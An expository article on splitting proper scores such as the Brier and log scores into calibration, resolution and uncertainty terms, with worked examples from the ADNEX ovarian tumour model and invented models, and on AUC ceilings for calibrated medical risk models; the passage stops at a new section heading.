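# Splitting proper scores into calibration and discrimination, and weighing the two in medical prediction

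## What a risk model is scored on

A clinical risk model takes facts about a patient, such as age, a blood marker or the size of a lump on a scan, and returns the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Some models are regression formulas with half a dozen inputs, and others are deep neural networks that process a whole electrocardiogram. Doctor and patient may use the probability to decide on surgery, a referral or another test.

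Evaluators test a risk model by comparing its predictions with the known outcomes of a group of patients. A proper scoring rule summarizes the comparison in one number. The best known is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. This number reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that predicted risks match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the disease. Discrimination means that patients with the disease get higher risks than patients without it. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, and the remedies differ, so it is useful to measure them separately. The mean score splits exactly into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for discrimination, and a term that depends only on how common the disease is.

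The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, computed 32 performance measures on ADNEX's predictions for 894 women from a later study, recruited between 2015 and 2019. The event being predicted is malignancy, which 434 of these women had, a prevalence of 49%. This evaluation is an external validation, meaning a test of a finished model on patients from another place, time or setting. Internal validation, such as cross-validation, uses only the population that supplied the development data, so a hospital elsewhere can learn much less from it about how the model would perform there.

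### Nobody observes a patient's true risk

Suppose ADNEX gives a woman a 20% risk that her tumour is malignant. Neither a malignant nor a benign result would refute that estimate. More data on her won't settle whether it was right, because she has only one outcome.

It is doubtful that a patient has a single true risk for a model to get right. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trace this to what philosophers call the reference class problem. A woman belongs to endlessly many groups (women of her age, women with her tumour size, women with both), each group has its own event rate, and choosing a model's predictors amounts to choosing the group. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, discusses the 87% risk of breast cancer that Angelina Jolie's doctors quoted to her, which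 presumably came from data on women with a particular gene mutation. A doctor who grouped women differently would have arrived at a different number.

Barreñada and colleagues also measured how much a patient's predicted risk can vary between defensible models. They set aside 100 patients with ovarian tumours and trained 59,400 models to predict malignancy, varying the type of model, the definitions of the predictors, the handling of missing values, the hospital that supplied the training data and the random sample drawn from it. With 10,000 synthetic training patients per model, the middle 95% of the predicted risks for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for the most extreme patient. When they varied only the random sample, the average span was 4 points. Some of the larger spread reflects real differences between hospitals rather than arbitrary modelling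 choices. Still, average discrimination over the same models was excellent throughout, so good performance in a population can coexist with very unstable predictions for individual patients.

Here, a patient's "true risk" q means the event rate among patients who look the same on the information the evaluator has chosen to use. Evaluators can only check predictions over groups, and both scores below are averages over patients.

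### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)² over all patients, where p is the predicted risk and y is the outcome, 1 if the patient has the event and 0 if not. A woman with a predicted risk of 20% has a squared error of 0.04 if her tumour is benign and 0.64 if it is malignant. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means that every prediction was either 0% or 100% and every one was wrong.

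The log score is the mean negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed outcome. For the same woman, it is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the tumour is benign and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it is malignant. Lower is again better, but the log score has no upper limit. If one patient with a predicted risk of exactly zero has the event, the mean becomes infinite, while the Brier score for that patient is 1.

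### Why the Brier score is strictly proper

A score is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for any P, where S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for reporting P when the truth is Q. Under strict properness, the two sides are equal only if P is Q.

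For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. A patient with true risk q has the event with probability q, at a cost of (1 − p)², and escapes it with probability 1 − q, at a cost of p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p².

Subtract q² and add it back:

q − q² + q² − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The prediction p appears only in the second term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the score is strictly proper. For a patient with a true risk of 30%, a prediction of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21, a prediction of 0.2 has 0.22, and a prediction of 0 has 0.30.

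The first term, q(1 − q), does not depend on the prediction, so even a model that predicted every q exactly would have a Brier score well above zero unless all the risks were near 0 or 1.

The log score is also proper. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and the derivative with respect to p is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p. This is negative for p below q, zero at q and positive above it, so the only minimum is at p = q.

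A small change can make a proper score improper. If the squared difference is replaced with the absolute difference, the expected score becomes q + p(1 − 2q). For any patient whose true risk q is under 50%, this is smallest at p = 0, so predicting zero risk gives the best expected score.

Accuracy at a fixed cut-off goes wrong in a similar way. Suppose the evaluator counts every patient with a predicted risk of 10% or more as "high risk" and reports the share of patients classified correctly. If a patient's true risk is 20%, a prediction of 20% classifies the patient as high risk, which is right one time in five. A prediction of 5% classifies the same patient as low risk, which is right four times in five, so the false prediction scores better on average. With a cut-off of 50%, no prediction has a higher expected accuracy than the true risk, but any prediction on the same side of 50% ties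 with it, so accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Van Calster and colleagues call this "semi-proper". Doctors rarely act at 50%, though. For surgery on ovarian tumours, the usual recommendation is 10%, for reasons related to treatment decisions.

The effect is surprisingly large. Van Calster and colleagues used a formula to simulate 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each, with a prevalence of about 30%, so they knew the true risks. They then distorted these by cutting every risk below 50% to a tenth of its value and moving every other risk nine-tenths of the way to 100%.

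| Mean result over the simulated datasets | True risks | Distorted risks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a 10% cut-off (higher is better) | 0.408 | 0.737 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.177 | 0.232 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.530 | 0.776 |

The distortion pushes everybody with a true risk under 50% below the 10% line, so the 10% cut-off works like a 50% cut-off, which maximizes accuracy. Calling every patient low risk would also have scored higher than the true risks, with an accuracy of about 0.70. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, gives the same warning about rare conditions, where a model that always predicts the majority class has high accuracy but no clinical value.

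The same thing happens with real patients. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, adjusting its risks to fit the observed rates better, its Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118 while its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 0.79 to 0.69. They fitted the adjustment on the same 894 women used to calculate these scores, which makes the new Brier score look slightly better than it should, but an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the better version.

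### Calibration, discrimination and sharpness

*Calibration.* Under the standard definition, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events assigned a probability of 30% occur 30% of the time in the long run. If a calibrated model gives each of 200 women a 10% risk of having a malignant tumour, about 20 of them should have one.

Calibration is defined by long-run frequencies, so a mismatch in a small sample may be due to chance. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts that the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, a rate of 53%. Perfect calibration would have meant about 7 wet days, so the apparent underestimation amounts to about one day.

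*Discrimination* is how well the predictions separate patients with the event from patients without it. A model discriminates well if most women with a malignant tumour have higher predicted risks than most women with a benign one. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in the 894 women, so it put about 91 of every 100 such pairs in the right order. That is unusually good. Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, reviewed 50 studies in 17 specialties and found a pooled AUC of 0.65.

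*Sharpness* is how far the predictions spread from their average, whether or not they are accurate. A model that gives half the women a risk of 2% and the other half 95% is sharper than one that gives every woman a risk between 40% and 60%. Sharpness can be computed without knowing the outcomes, so it doesn't make a model good by itself. Predictions of 2% and 95% assigned by coin toss would be just as sharp.

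### Two bad models

Suppose a model gives each of the 894 women the same risk, the prevalence of 49%. It is perfectly calibrated, since 49% of the women given 49% have a malignant tumour. But its AUC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie, and it is useless for deciding whom to operate on. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart (2023) go further in *Calibeating*, claiming that a person or program forecasting a long sequence of events can always bring calibration error as close to zero as desired, even without expertise. They conclude that the Brier score is the better test.

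For the opposite case, Van Calster and colleagues suggest dividing all of ADNEX's risks by 100. The order of the women doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.91. But a woman whose predicted risk was 95% now has one of 0.95%, and no surgeon would offer her the more extensive operation at that risk. No predicted risk exceeds 1%, so each of the 434 malignant tumours has a squared error of at least 0.98. The Brier score rises from 0.133 to about 0.48, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 49% for every woman.

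The divided model therefore has a much worse Brier score than the constant prediction. But anyone who spots the mistake can multiply by 100 and recover ADNEX's predictions, whereas no rescaling of a constant can give two women different risks. The total score doesn't show how much of the loss someone could repair, so we have to split it into calibration and discrimination to find out.

### The null score and the scaled Brier score

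The 0.25 of the constant model is the null score, the Brier score of a model that gives every patient the prevalence. For prevalence d it equals d(1 − d), by the same algebra as in the proof with both p and q set to d. It is 0.25 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. (Anyone checking these against Van Calster and colleagues will find the 0.09 next to a prevalence of 0.01, which is a slip for 0.1.)

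A raw Brier score means little until the reader knows the prevalence. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) gives the example of two diagnosticians who saw different patients. The first scored 0.13 and the second 0.23, where lower is better, but 10% of the first one's patients had the disease, against 45% of the second one's. The null scores, obtained by quoting the prevalence to every patient, are 0.09 and 0.2475, so the first diagnostician did worse than the null score and the second did slightly better.

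The scaled Brier score builds in this comparison:

scaled Brier score = 1 − (Brier score ÷ null score).

The scaled score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for the null model, and negative for anything worse than the null model. Yates's diagnosticians score −0.44 and 0.07, ADNEX scores 0.47, and ADNEX with its predicted risks divided by 100 scores about −0.9. Within a single dataset, scaling does not change which model scores best, because it divides every model's score by the same number.

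Readers tend to expect higher scaled Brier scores than the available predictors allow. In the simulation above, even the *true* risks scored only 0.16, with an AUC of 0.75, and no model using the same predictors could have done better. A low score may mean that the model is poor or that the predictors don't determine much of the outcome.

### From weather forecasts to abdominal pain

Most of these methods come from meteorology. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, complained that verification schemes gave forecasters a reason to game the score instead of stating what they believed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed the squared-error score as one that could not influence a forecaster in an undesirable way. He summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2, twice the values used today. In his worked example,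 it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A constant forecast of 30% scores 0.42 on his scale, a constant 20% scores 0.44, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

Brier also saw that agreement between forecast and observed rates was not enough. He wrote that the most useful forecasts fall into the extreme classes. His score improves only if the forecaster makes more of these forecasts while keeping them accurate. Others developed the general theory around the same time. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Good (1952) with the log score and McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of properness.

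Sanders published the first split of the Brier score in 1963, for forecasts restricted to a limited set of values such as tenths. One part measured calibration, and the other measured how well the forecaster had sorted the occasions. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) divided the sorting part again, giving the three terms that most people now use: uncertainty, reliability and resolution. In 1983 DeGroot and Fienberg developed the idea of refinement, which ranks calibrated forecasters by how finely they sort. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split beyond squared error to proper scores in general.

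Medical researchers took up the subject in a series of papers from 1978. In *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*, Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard (1978) used data from a Copenhagen study of computer-aided diagnosis in patients with acute abdominal pain. The second paper is about calibration, which requires that diagnoses given a 90% probability be correct nine times out of ten. They looked for overconfidence and for a tendency to diagnose common diseases too often. In the third paper, Hilden and colleagues turned to scoring rules, argued that a rule should be proper, and separated discriminatory ability, sharpness and reliability.

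Researchers never settled on standard terms. "Resolution" is the most confusing, because Sanders used it for a quantity that forecasters should make small and Murphy used it for one they should make large. "Reliability" is almost as confusing, because a high value of the reliability term means poor calibration.

| Term | What it measures | Rival names | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration term | Score lost because predicted risks differ from observed rates | Reliability (Sanders, Murphy); reliability-in-the-small (Yates); calibration score (Foster and Hart) | Smaller |
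| Resolution term | Score gained because groups with different predictions have different event rates | Murphy resolution (Yates) | Larger |
| Refinement loss | Score left after perfect recalibration | Resolution (Sanders); Sanders resolution (Yates); refinement score (Foster and Hart) | Smaller |
| Uncertainty term | Score of a model that gives everyone the prevalence | Null Brier score; outcome index variance (Yates) | Fixed by the prevalence |
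| Scaled Brier score | Improvement over the null score, as a share of it | Brier skill score; index of prediction accuracy | Larger |
| Log score | Mean negative log of the probability given to what happened | Log loss; cross-entropy; ignorance score | Smaller |
| AUC | Chance of ranking a random pair correctly | AUROC; c statistic; concordance probability | Larger |

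## Splitting the score by hand

Splitting a Brier score takes no special software. The evaluator lists each predicted risk, the number of patients who received it, and how many of them had the event. In this invented example, models A and B predict the same event in the same 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have it, so the prevalence is 20%.

| Model | Predicted risk | Patients | Events | Event rate |
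|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| A | 30% | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| B | 20% | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| B | 70% | 400 | 170 | 42.5% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its two groups don't differ much in risk. Model B overstates the risk in both groups and predicts 400 events, twice the true number. But its high-risk group is smaller than A's and still contains more of the patients who had the event.

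B's Brier score is the mean squared error of its predictions. Among patients given a prediction of 20%, the squared error is 0.64 for each of the 30 with the event and 0.04 for each of the 570 without it. Among those given 70%, it is 0.09 for each of the 170 with the event and 0.49 for each of the 230 without it. The errors add up to 170 over 1,000 patients, so the score is 0.170. The same calculation gives 0.150 for A. A model that gives everybody 20% gets the null score, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160, which is better than B's.

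B is clearly the better model by AUC. There are 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one patient with the event and one without. B ranks 96,900 of them correctly and ties on 56,200. Each tie counts as half, so B's AUC is (96,900 + 28,100) ÷ 160,000 = 0.781. A ranks 67,500 correctly and ties on 75,000, which gives 0.656.

### Miscalibration and refinement loss

Take all the patients who received the same predicted risk p, and call their event rate o. A share o of them have the event, with a squared error of (1 − p)², and the rest have a squared error of p². The mean for the group is

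o(1 − p)² + (1 − o)p² = (p − o)² + o(1 − o).

This is the algebra that proved the Brier score proper, with the observed event rate in place of the true risk. To get the score for all patients, average over the groups, giving each group a weight w equal to its share of the patients:

Brier score = Σ w(p − o)² + Σ w·o(1 − o),

where Σ means "add up over the groups". The sum with p in it is the miscalibration term, and the sum without p is the refinement loss. For model B,

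- miscalibration = 0.6 × (0.20 − 0.05)² + 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.425)² = 0.04375
- refinement loss = 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.425 × 0.575 = 0.12625

and they add up to 0.170. Model A has no miscalibration, so its whole score of 0.150 is refinement loss.

The refinement loss contains only event rates, but Yates points out that the model still influences it, because the predictions determine which patients are grouped together. He imagines an analyst who forecasts 0%, 20%, 40% and so on for occasions when the Dow Jones average goes on to rise, and 10%, 30%, 50% and so on for all the others. The refinement loss is zero because no forecast value mixes rises with non-rises, yet the numbers make no sense as probabilities. The refinement loss uses predicted risks only to group patients, so dividing all of ADNEX's risks by 100 left it unchanged but ruined the Brier score.

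Recalibration can't reduce the refinement loss, but a better model might. Suppose B's high-risk group contains 200 patients with a risk of 25% and 200 with a risk of 60%, and a blood test that B doesn't use would tell them apart. Separating them would cut the refinement loss by 0.4 × 0.175² = 0.01225, to 0.114. Kull and Flach (2015) call the avoidable part the grouping loss and the remainder the irreducible loss. They also divide miscalibration into two, which makes four terms. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes Kull and Flach's split as complementary to Murphy's rather than identical to it. Detecting the grouping loss requires information about the patients beyond B's predictions and the outcomes.

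### Resolution and uncertainty

The refinement loss is hard to judge by itself because it depends on the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, it can't exceed 0.0099, however badly the model sorts patients. Murphy's three-part split therefore compares the refinement loss with the null score.

The event rates of the groups, weighted by group size, average out to the prevalence d, so Σ w·o = d. Hence

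Σ w·o(1 − o) = d − Σ w·o².

The spread of the event rates around the prevalence is

Σ w(o − d)² = Σ w·o² − d².

Use the second line to replace Σ w·o² in the first, and the refinement loss becomes d(1 − d) − Σ w(o − d)². The full split is then

Brier score = Σ w(p − o)² − Σ w(o − d)² + d(1 − d),

or miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty. Statisticians will recognize the step as the rule that total variance is the variance within groups plus the variance between them.

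The resolution term for B is 0.6 × (0.05 − 0.20)² + 0.4 × (0.425 − 0.20)² = 0.03375. For A, it is 0.010, because both event rates lie 0.10 from the prevalence.

| | A | B | B recalibrated | 20% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.04375 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.010 | 0.03375 | 0.03375 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.160 |
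| Scaled Brier score | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.656 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.5 |

A model beats the null score exactly when its resolution is larger than its miscalibration. B has more than three times the resolution of A, but its miscalibration is larger still. "B recalibrated" is the same model with 5% in place of 20% and 42.5% in place of 70%. It scores 0.126, the best in the table, and an evaluator who compared only the totals for A and B would have thrown it away. (With real patients, some of the apparent gain would be chance, as with the recalibrated ADNEX. And a better score doesn't by itself show that a model improves treatment.)

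Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that if two forecasters have the same Brier score, neither can be better on both calibration and discrimination. This follows from the formula when both face the same events. Uncertainty is then the same for both, so the forecaster with lower miscalibration must have resolution lower by the same amount. They take this as a sign of how difficult it is to be good at both. That seems too strong, because the tension comes from holding the total score fixed. Recalibrating B removes all its miscalibration without reducing its resolution.

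### Terms as differences between scores

Murphy's own derivation was long. Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a much shorter route that also makes the terms easier to explain to a clinician. Score three sets of predictions on the same patients: the original ones, the recalibrated ones, and the prevalence for everyone. Then

- miscalibration = original score − recalibrated score
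- resolution = prevalence score − recalibrated score
- uncertainty = prevalence score

For B, miscalibration is 0.170 − 0.12625 = 0.04375, resolution is 0.160 − 0.12625 = 0.03375, and uncertainty is 0.160. Miscalibration is how much recalibration would lower the score. Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated model's score would be than the score from predicting the prevalence for everyone. *Calibration in Context* (2026) defines the terms as score differences and calls resolution "discrimination".

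The same arithmetic works for any recalibration method and any reference forecast, so the analyst has to choose both. Siegert argues that the reference should be whatever people would use without the model, and that the average event rate is often a poor choice. Suppose a hospital already uses model A. Then A's score of 0.150 replaces the uncertainty term, and B's resolution falls from 0.034 to 0.150 − 0.126 = 0.024, which is the fair estimate of what B could add at that hospital. B's miscalibration stays at 0.044.

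The size of each term also depends on the recalibration method. Siegert split the Brier score of 0.139 for 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. Replacing the forecasts with the event rates in five bins gave a miscalibration term of 0.022 and a resolution term of 0.125. Fitting a smooth logistic curve to the same forecasts gave 0.010 and 0.113, so the miscalibration term was about twice as large with bins as with the curve. Models A and B avoid this problem because each makes only two different predictions, and the event rates of the two groups are the obvious replacements. Most clinical models give nearly every patient a different risk, so the analyst has to choose a method.

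### The same split for any proper score

Jochen Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* shows that nothing in the split is special to squared error. Write S(p, o) for the mean penalty in a group with predicted risk p and event rate o. Two quantities follow from it:

- The entropy H(o) = S(o, o) is the penalty that remains when the prediction equals the event rate.
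- The divergence D(p, o) = S(p, o) − S(o, o) is the extra penalty for predicting p instead.

For a strictly proper score, the divergence is zero if p = o and positive otherwise. That is just the definition of strict properness. For the Brier score, the entropy is o(1 − o) and the divergence is (p − o)². For the log score, the divergence is

D(p, o) = o ln(o/p) + (1 − o) ln((1 − o)/(1 − p)),

known elsewhere as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

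The mean score is Σ w·D(p, o) + Σ w·H(o), which is the two-part split. For the three-part version, consider what happens if every patient gets the prevalence d. The mean score is then Σ w·S(d, o). For a fixed prediction, the penalty is a straight-line function of the event rate, so averaging over the groups gives S(d, d), or H(d). But each S(d, o) is also H(o) + D(d, o). Therefore Σ w·H(o) = H(d) − Σ w·D(d, o), and

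mean score = Σ w·D(p, o) − Σ w·D(d, o) + H(d).

The three terms are again miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. DeGroot and Fienberg had already derived a similar split of any proper score for binary events. Bröcker's version covers any finite number of outcomes. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves the two-part split for sequences of forecasts under every proper score, as long as all forecasts in a bin have the same value.

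Here are the log scores of the two models, with small discrepancies from rounding:

| | A | B | B recalibrated | 20% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.121 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.032 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Log score | 0.468 | 0.513 | 0.392 | 0.500 |

The log score ranks A, the null model and B in the same order as the Brier score, but the relative distances between them differ. On the Brier score, B falls short of the null model by exactly as much as A beats it. On the log score, A's gain is about two and a half times B's shortfall. Absolute sizes aren't comparable between the scores. For example, in the solar flare forecasts analysed in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the uncertainty term for the same flares is 0.211 under the Brier score and 0.614 under the log score.

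The Brier and log scores can even rank forecasts differently. If B predicts 66% for its high-risk group instead of 70%, its Brier score becomes 0.162, still worse than the null score of 0.160, but its log score becomes 0.494, better than the null score of 0.500. So whether this version of B is "worse than useless" depends on the score. More patients wouldn't settle it because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

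Siegert's subtraction also works for improper scores, but the terms can lose their meaning. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of zero, and 200 of 1,000 patients have events. Its mean absolute error is 0.20. Recalibrating the model gives everyone a risk of 20%, which raises the error to 0.32. The miscalibration term is then 0.20 − 0.32 = −0.12, so the miscalibrated model gets a better score than the recalibrated one.

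### Sharpness, resolution and AUC

People use all three of these to describe how well a model separates patients, and they can differ widely for the same model.

A simple measure of sharpness is the variance of the predicted risks. Under the Brier score, resolution is the variance of the *event rates* across groups of patients with the same predicted risk. In a calibrated model, the predicted risks equal the event rates, so the two variances are equal. For A, both are 0.010. For B, the variance is 0.060 for the predicted risks but only 0.034 for the event rates, because its two predictions are 50 percentage points apart while the event rates differ by 37.5 points.

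Without calibration, sharpness and resolution can be equal only by coincidence. If A predicted 20% and 40% instead of 10% and 30%, both would still be 0.010, even though every prediction would be ten percentage points too high. Predictions assigned by coin toss can be sharp, but they have no resolution except by chance.

Resolution can also exceed sharpness. In an example from the manual for Stata's *brier* command, a local pundit forecasts 20 basketball games. The variance of the forecasts is 0.044 and the resolution is 0.088. With only about four games per group, chance must account for some of that resolution, but the pundit does seem to have known more than the forecasts showed. The manual describes forecast variance as the amount of discrimination "being attempted", which is a good way to think of sharpness.

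*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) uses "sharpness" for a quantity that rises as the refinement error falls, and Bröcker mentions "sharpness term" as another name for the resolution term. Readers can't tell from the name alone whether a reported value was calculated using the outcomes, so they have to check the formula.

Unlike resolution, AUC depends on the order of the predictions. Suppose a programming error swaps B's labels, so that the 600 low-risk patients get 70% and the 400 high-risk patients get 20%. The groups are the same, so the resolution is still 0.034, but the AUC drops from 0.781 to 0.219 and the Brier score rises to 0.400. High resolution means that the model has found groups with different risks, but the riskier group may not have the higher predicted risk.

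AUC also ignores how far apart the risks are. Cook observes in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (2007) that separating a patient at 1.0% risk from one at 1.1% can count as much as separating 5% from 20%, though only the larger difference is likely to affect treatment. Cook followed 26,901 women for cardiovascular disease. A model with age, blood pressure and smoking had an AUC of 0.76. Adding any one of three cholesterol measures raised it only to 0.77, although each was a highly significant predictor.

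AUC and resolution can rank calibrated models in opposite orders. Suppose model C finds 40 patients who are certain to have the event, gives them 100%, and gives the other 960 patients their event rate of 16.7%. Its AUC is 0.60, below A's 0.656, because the 40 patients are just a fifth of those with the event, which leaves most pairs tied. But its resolution is 0.027, against 0.010 for A, because resolution squares the distance from the prevalence, so the 40 patients at 100% contribute a great deal.

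Yates divided the Brier score in another way that needs no groups, so it works when every patient has a different risk. The score equals the uncertainty term, plus the variance of the predictions, plus the squared difference between the mean prediction and the prevalence, minus twice the covariance of predictions and outcomes. For B this is 0.160 + 0.060 + 0.040 − 0.090 = 0.170. Most of B's miscalibration of 0.044 comes from predicting too high on average, which accounts for 0.040. Yates considers the covariance central to forecasting skill. It turns negative if someone swaps the labels, an error that can't be detected from resolution. Yates also splits the variance of the predictions into the minimum needed for the observed covariance and an excess that he treats as noise. Merkle and Hartman find the excess hard to compare across forecasters because it also depends on the covariance.

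### Maximizing sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose choosing between forecasts by maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because sharpness, as they stress, is a property of the predictions alone.

For the Brier score, the rule follows from the split. A calibrated model has no miscalibration, and its resolution equals the variance of its predictions, so

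Brier score = uncertainty − variance of the predictions.

Among calibrated models tested on the same patients, the sharpest one always has the best Brier score. The recalibrated B's predictions have a variance of 0.034 and A's have a variance of 0.010, and the difference of 0.024 equals the gap between their Brier scores.

Bröcker, commenting on an earlier version of the principle, gives a result that holds for every strictly proper score. The recalibrated version of any model has a strictly better expected score than any other predictions made from that model's output, whether by relabelling the risks, merging groups or adding random noise. He thinks this can count as an answer to the conjecture about sharpness. It is a narrower claim than the original principle because it compares only predictions derived from the same model.

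It does settle the case of A and B. Anyone who has B can imitate A by throwing information away. They give the label 10% to a random 13 in 18 of B's low-risk patients and a random one in six of its high-risk patients, and the label 30% to everybody else. On average, the 10% group will have 500 patients and 50 events, and the 30% group will have 500 patients and 150 events, which are A's figures. Bröcker calls B "sufficient" for A in this case. Therefore *no* proper score can give A a better expected result than the recalibrated B.

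That guarantee doesn't hold for B as it stands, because a sufficient model may still score worse if it is miscalibrated, as B does on both scores above. The guarantee also doesn't apply when neither model can imitate the other, as with A and C. A can't single out the 40 certain patients that C finds, and C can't single out A's 500 patients at 10%. Bröcker thinks it plausible that the ranking of such models depends on the score. The clinical choice would also depend on the purpose. A doctor who treats at 15% or above would treat all 1,000 patients if using C and only 500 if using A, but C would be more useful for finding patients who need a drastic treatment.

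### A ceiling on discrimination

A calibrated model usually can't have an AUC of 1. If 500 patients have a predicted risk of 30% and the prediction is right, 150 of them have the event and 350 don't, and the model ties on every pair between them. Some patients at 10% will also have the event while others at 30% don't, and the model orders those pairs wrongly. Jiang, Menon and colleagues (2012) also point out in *Doubly Optimized Calibrated Support Vector Machine (DOC-SVM)* that perfect calibration produces wrongly ordered pairs unless all predictions are 0 or 1. Model A has 17,500 wrongly ordered pairs and 75,000 ties.

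The size of the limit is easy to work out. Draw two patients at random from a large population, with risks r and s, where r is the higher. The chance that only the patient at r has the event is r(1 − s), and the chance that only the patient at s has it is s(1 − r). Subtract one from the other and r − s remains. Exactly one of the two has the event with an overall probability of 2d(1 − d), so for a calibrated model

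AUC = ½ + (mean difference in risk between two random patients) ÷ 4d(1 − d).

For A, half of all random pairs differ by 0.20 and the other half don't differ, so the mean difference is 0.10 and the AUC is 0.5 + 0.10 ÷ 0.64 = 0.656, as before.

If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the prevalence is 50% and the risks of two random patients differ by a third on average. The AUC is therefore ½ + ⅓ = 5/6, or 0.83. The variance of the risks is 1/12, so the Brier score is ¼ − 1/12 = 1/6. Diamond published the 0.83 limit in 1992, and R-bloggers' *0.83 is a Special AUC* reaches the same number by integration. No model could do better with those patients and predictors, but one pair in six would still be in the wrong order.

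Cook cites work by Gail and Pfeiffer showing that the maximum AUC varies with the distribution of risk, so it is not always 0.83. With an average risk of 10%, the maximum is 0.63 if nearly everyone's risk is close to 10%, and it approaches 1 as the risks move apart. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 at a prevalence of 49%, which is possible because the risks of women with ovarian tumours are closer to the extremes than evenly spread risks would be.

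Prevalence also affects the AUC. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) compares two uniform distributions of risk, each two percentage points wide, with averages of 1% and 50%. It reports AUCs of 0.668 and 0.507, respectively. The first is higher because the difference between 0% and 2% is large relative to a prevalence of 1%, while 49% and 51% are practically the same risk.

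The AUC is 1 only if the mean difference in the formula equals 2d(1 − d), which requires every risk to be 0 or 1. *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) describes this perfect model as having two risk categories, one containing only patients with the disease and the other only people without it. The resolution then equals the uncertainty, and the Brier score is zero.

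Ranking patients by their true risk gives the highest expected AUC that the predictors allow, and the true risks are calibrated. That maximum depends on how much information the predictors contain about the outcome. Cook describes a trade-off between calibration and discrimination, as do Jiang and colleagues, but the term is misleading if it suggests that a model could discriminate better by giving up calibration.

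Cook suggests that risks of 0 or 1 may be realistic in diagnosis, where the patient already has the disease or doesn't, but not in predicting a heart attack over ten years. Yet when a woman is awaiting surgery for an ovarian tumour, the tumour is already malignant or benign, and nobody knows which. Among women with the same age, scan and blood test results, some have malignant tumours and others benign ones. For the evaluator, her risk is therefore between 0 and 1 until a test can tell the two groups apart.

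The ceiling is a fairer standard than 1 for judging an AUC. Cook calculates that in a population with an average ten-year risk of 10%, where 1% of people have a risk above 40%, a perfectly calibrated model can reach an AUC of at most 0.76. If the average risk is 2.5% and 1% of people are above 23%, the maximum is 0.89. An AUC of 0.75 would therefore be close to the maximum in the first population but well below it in the second.

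## Estimating the components from a validation sample

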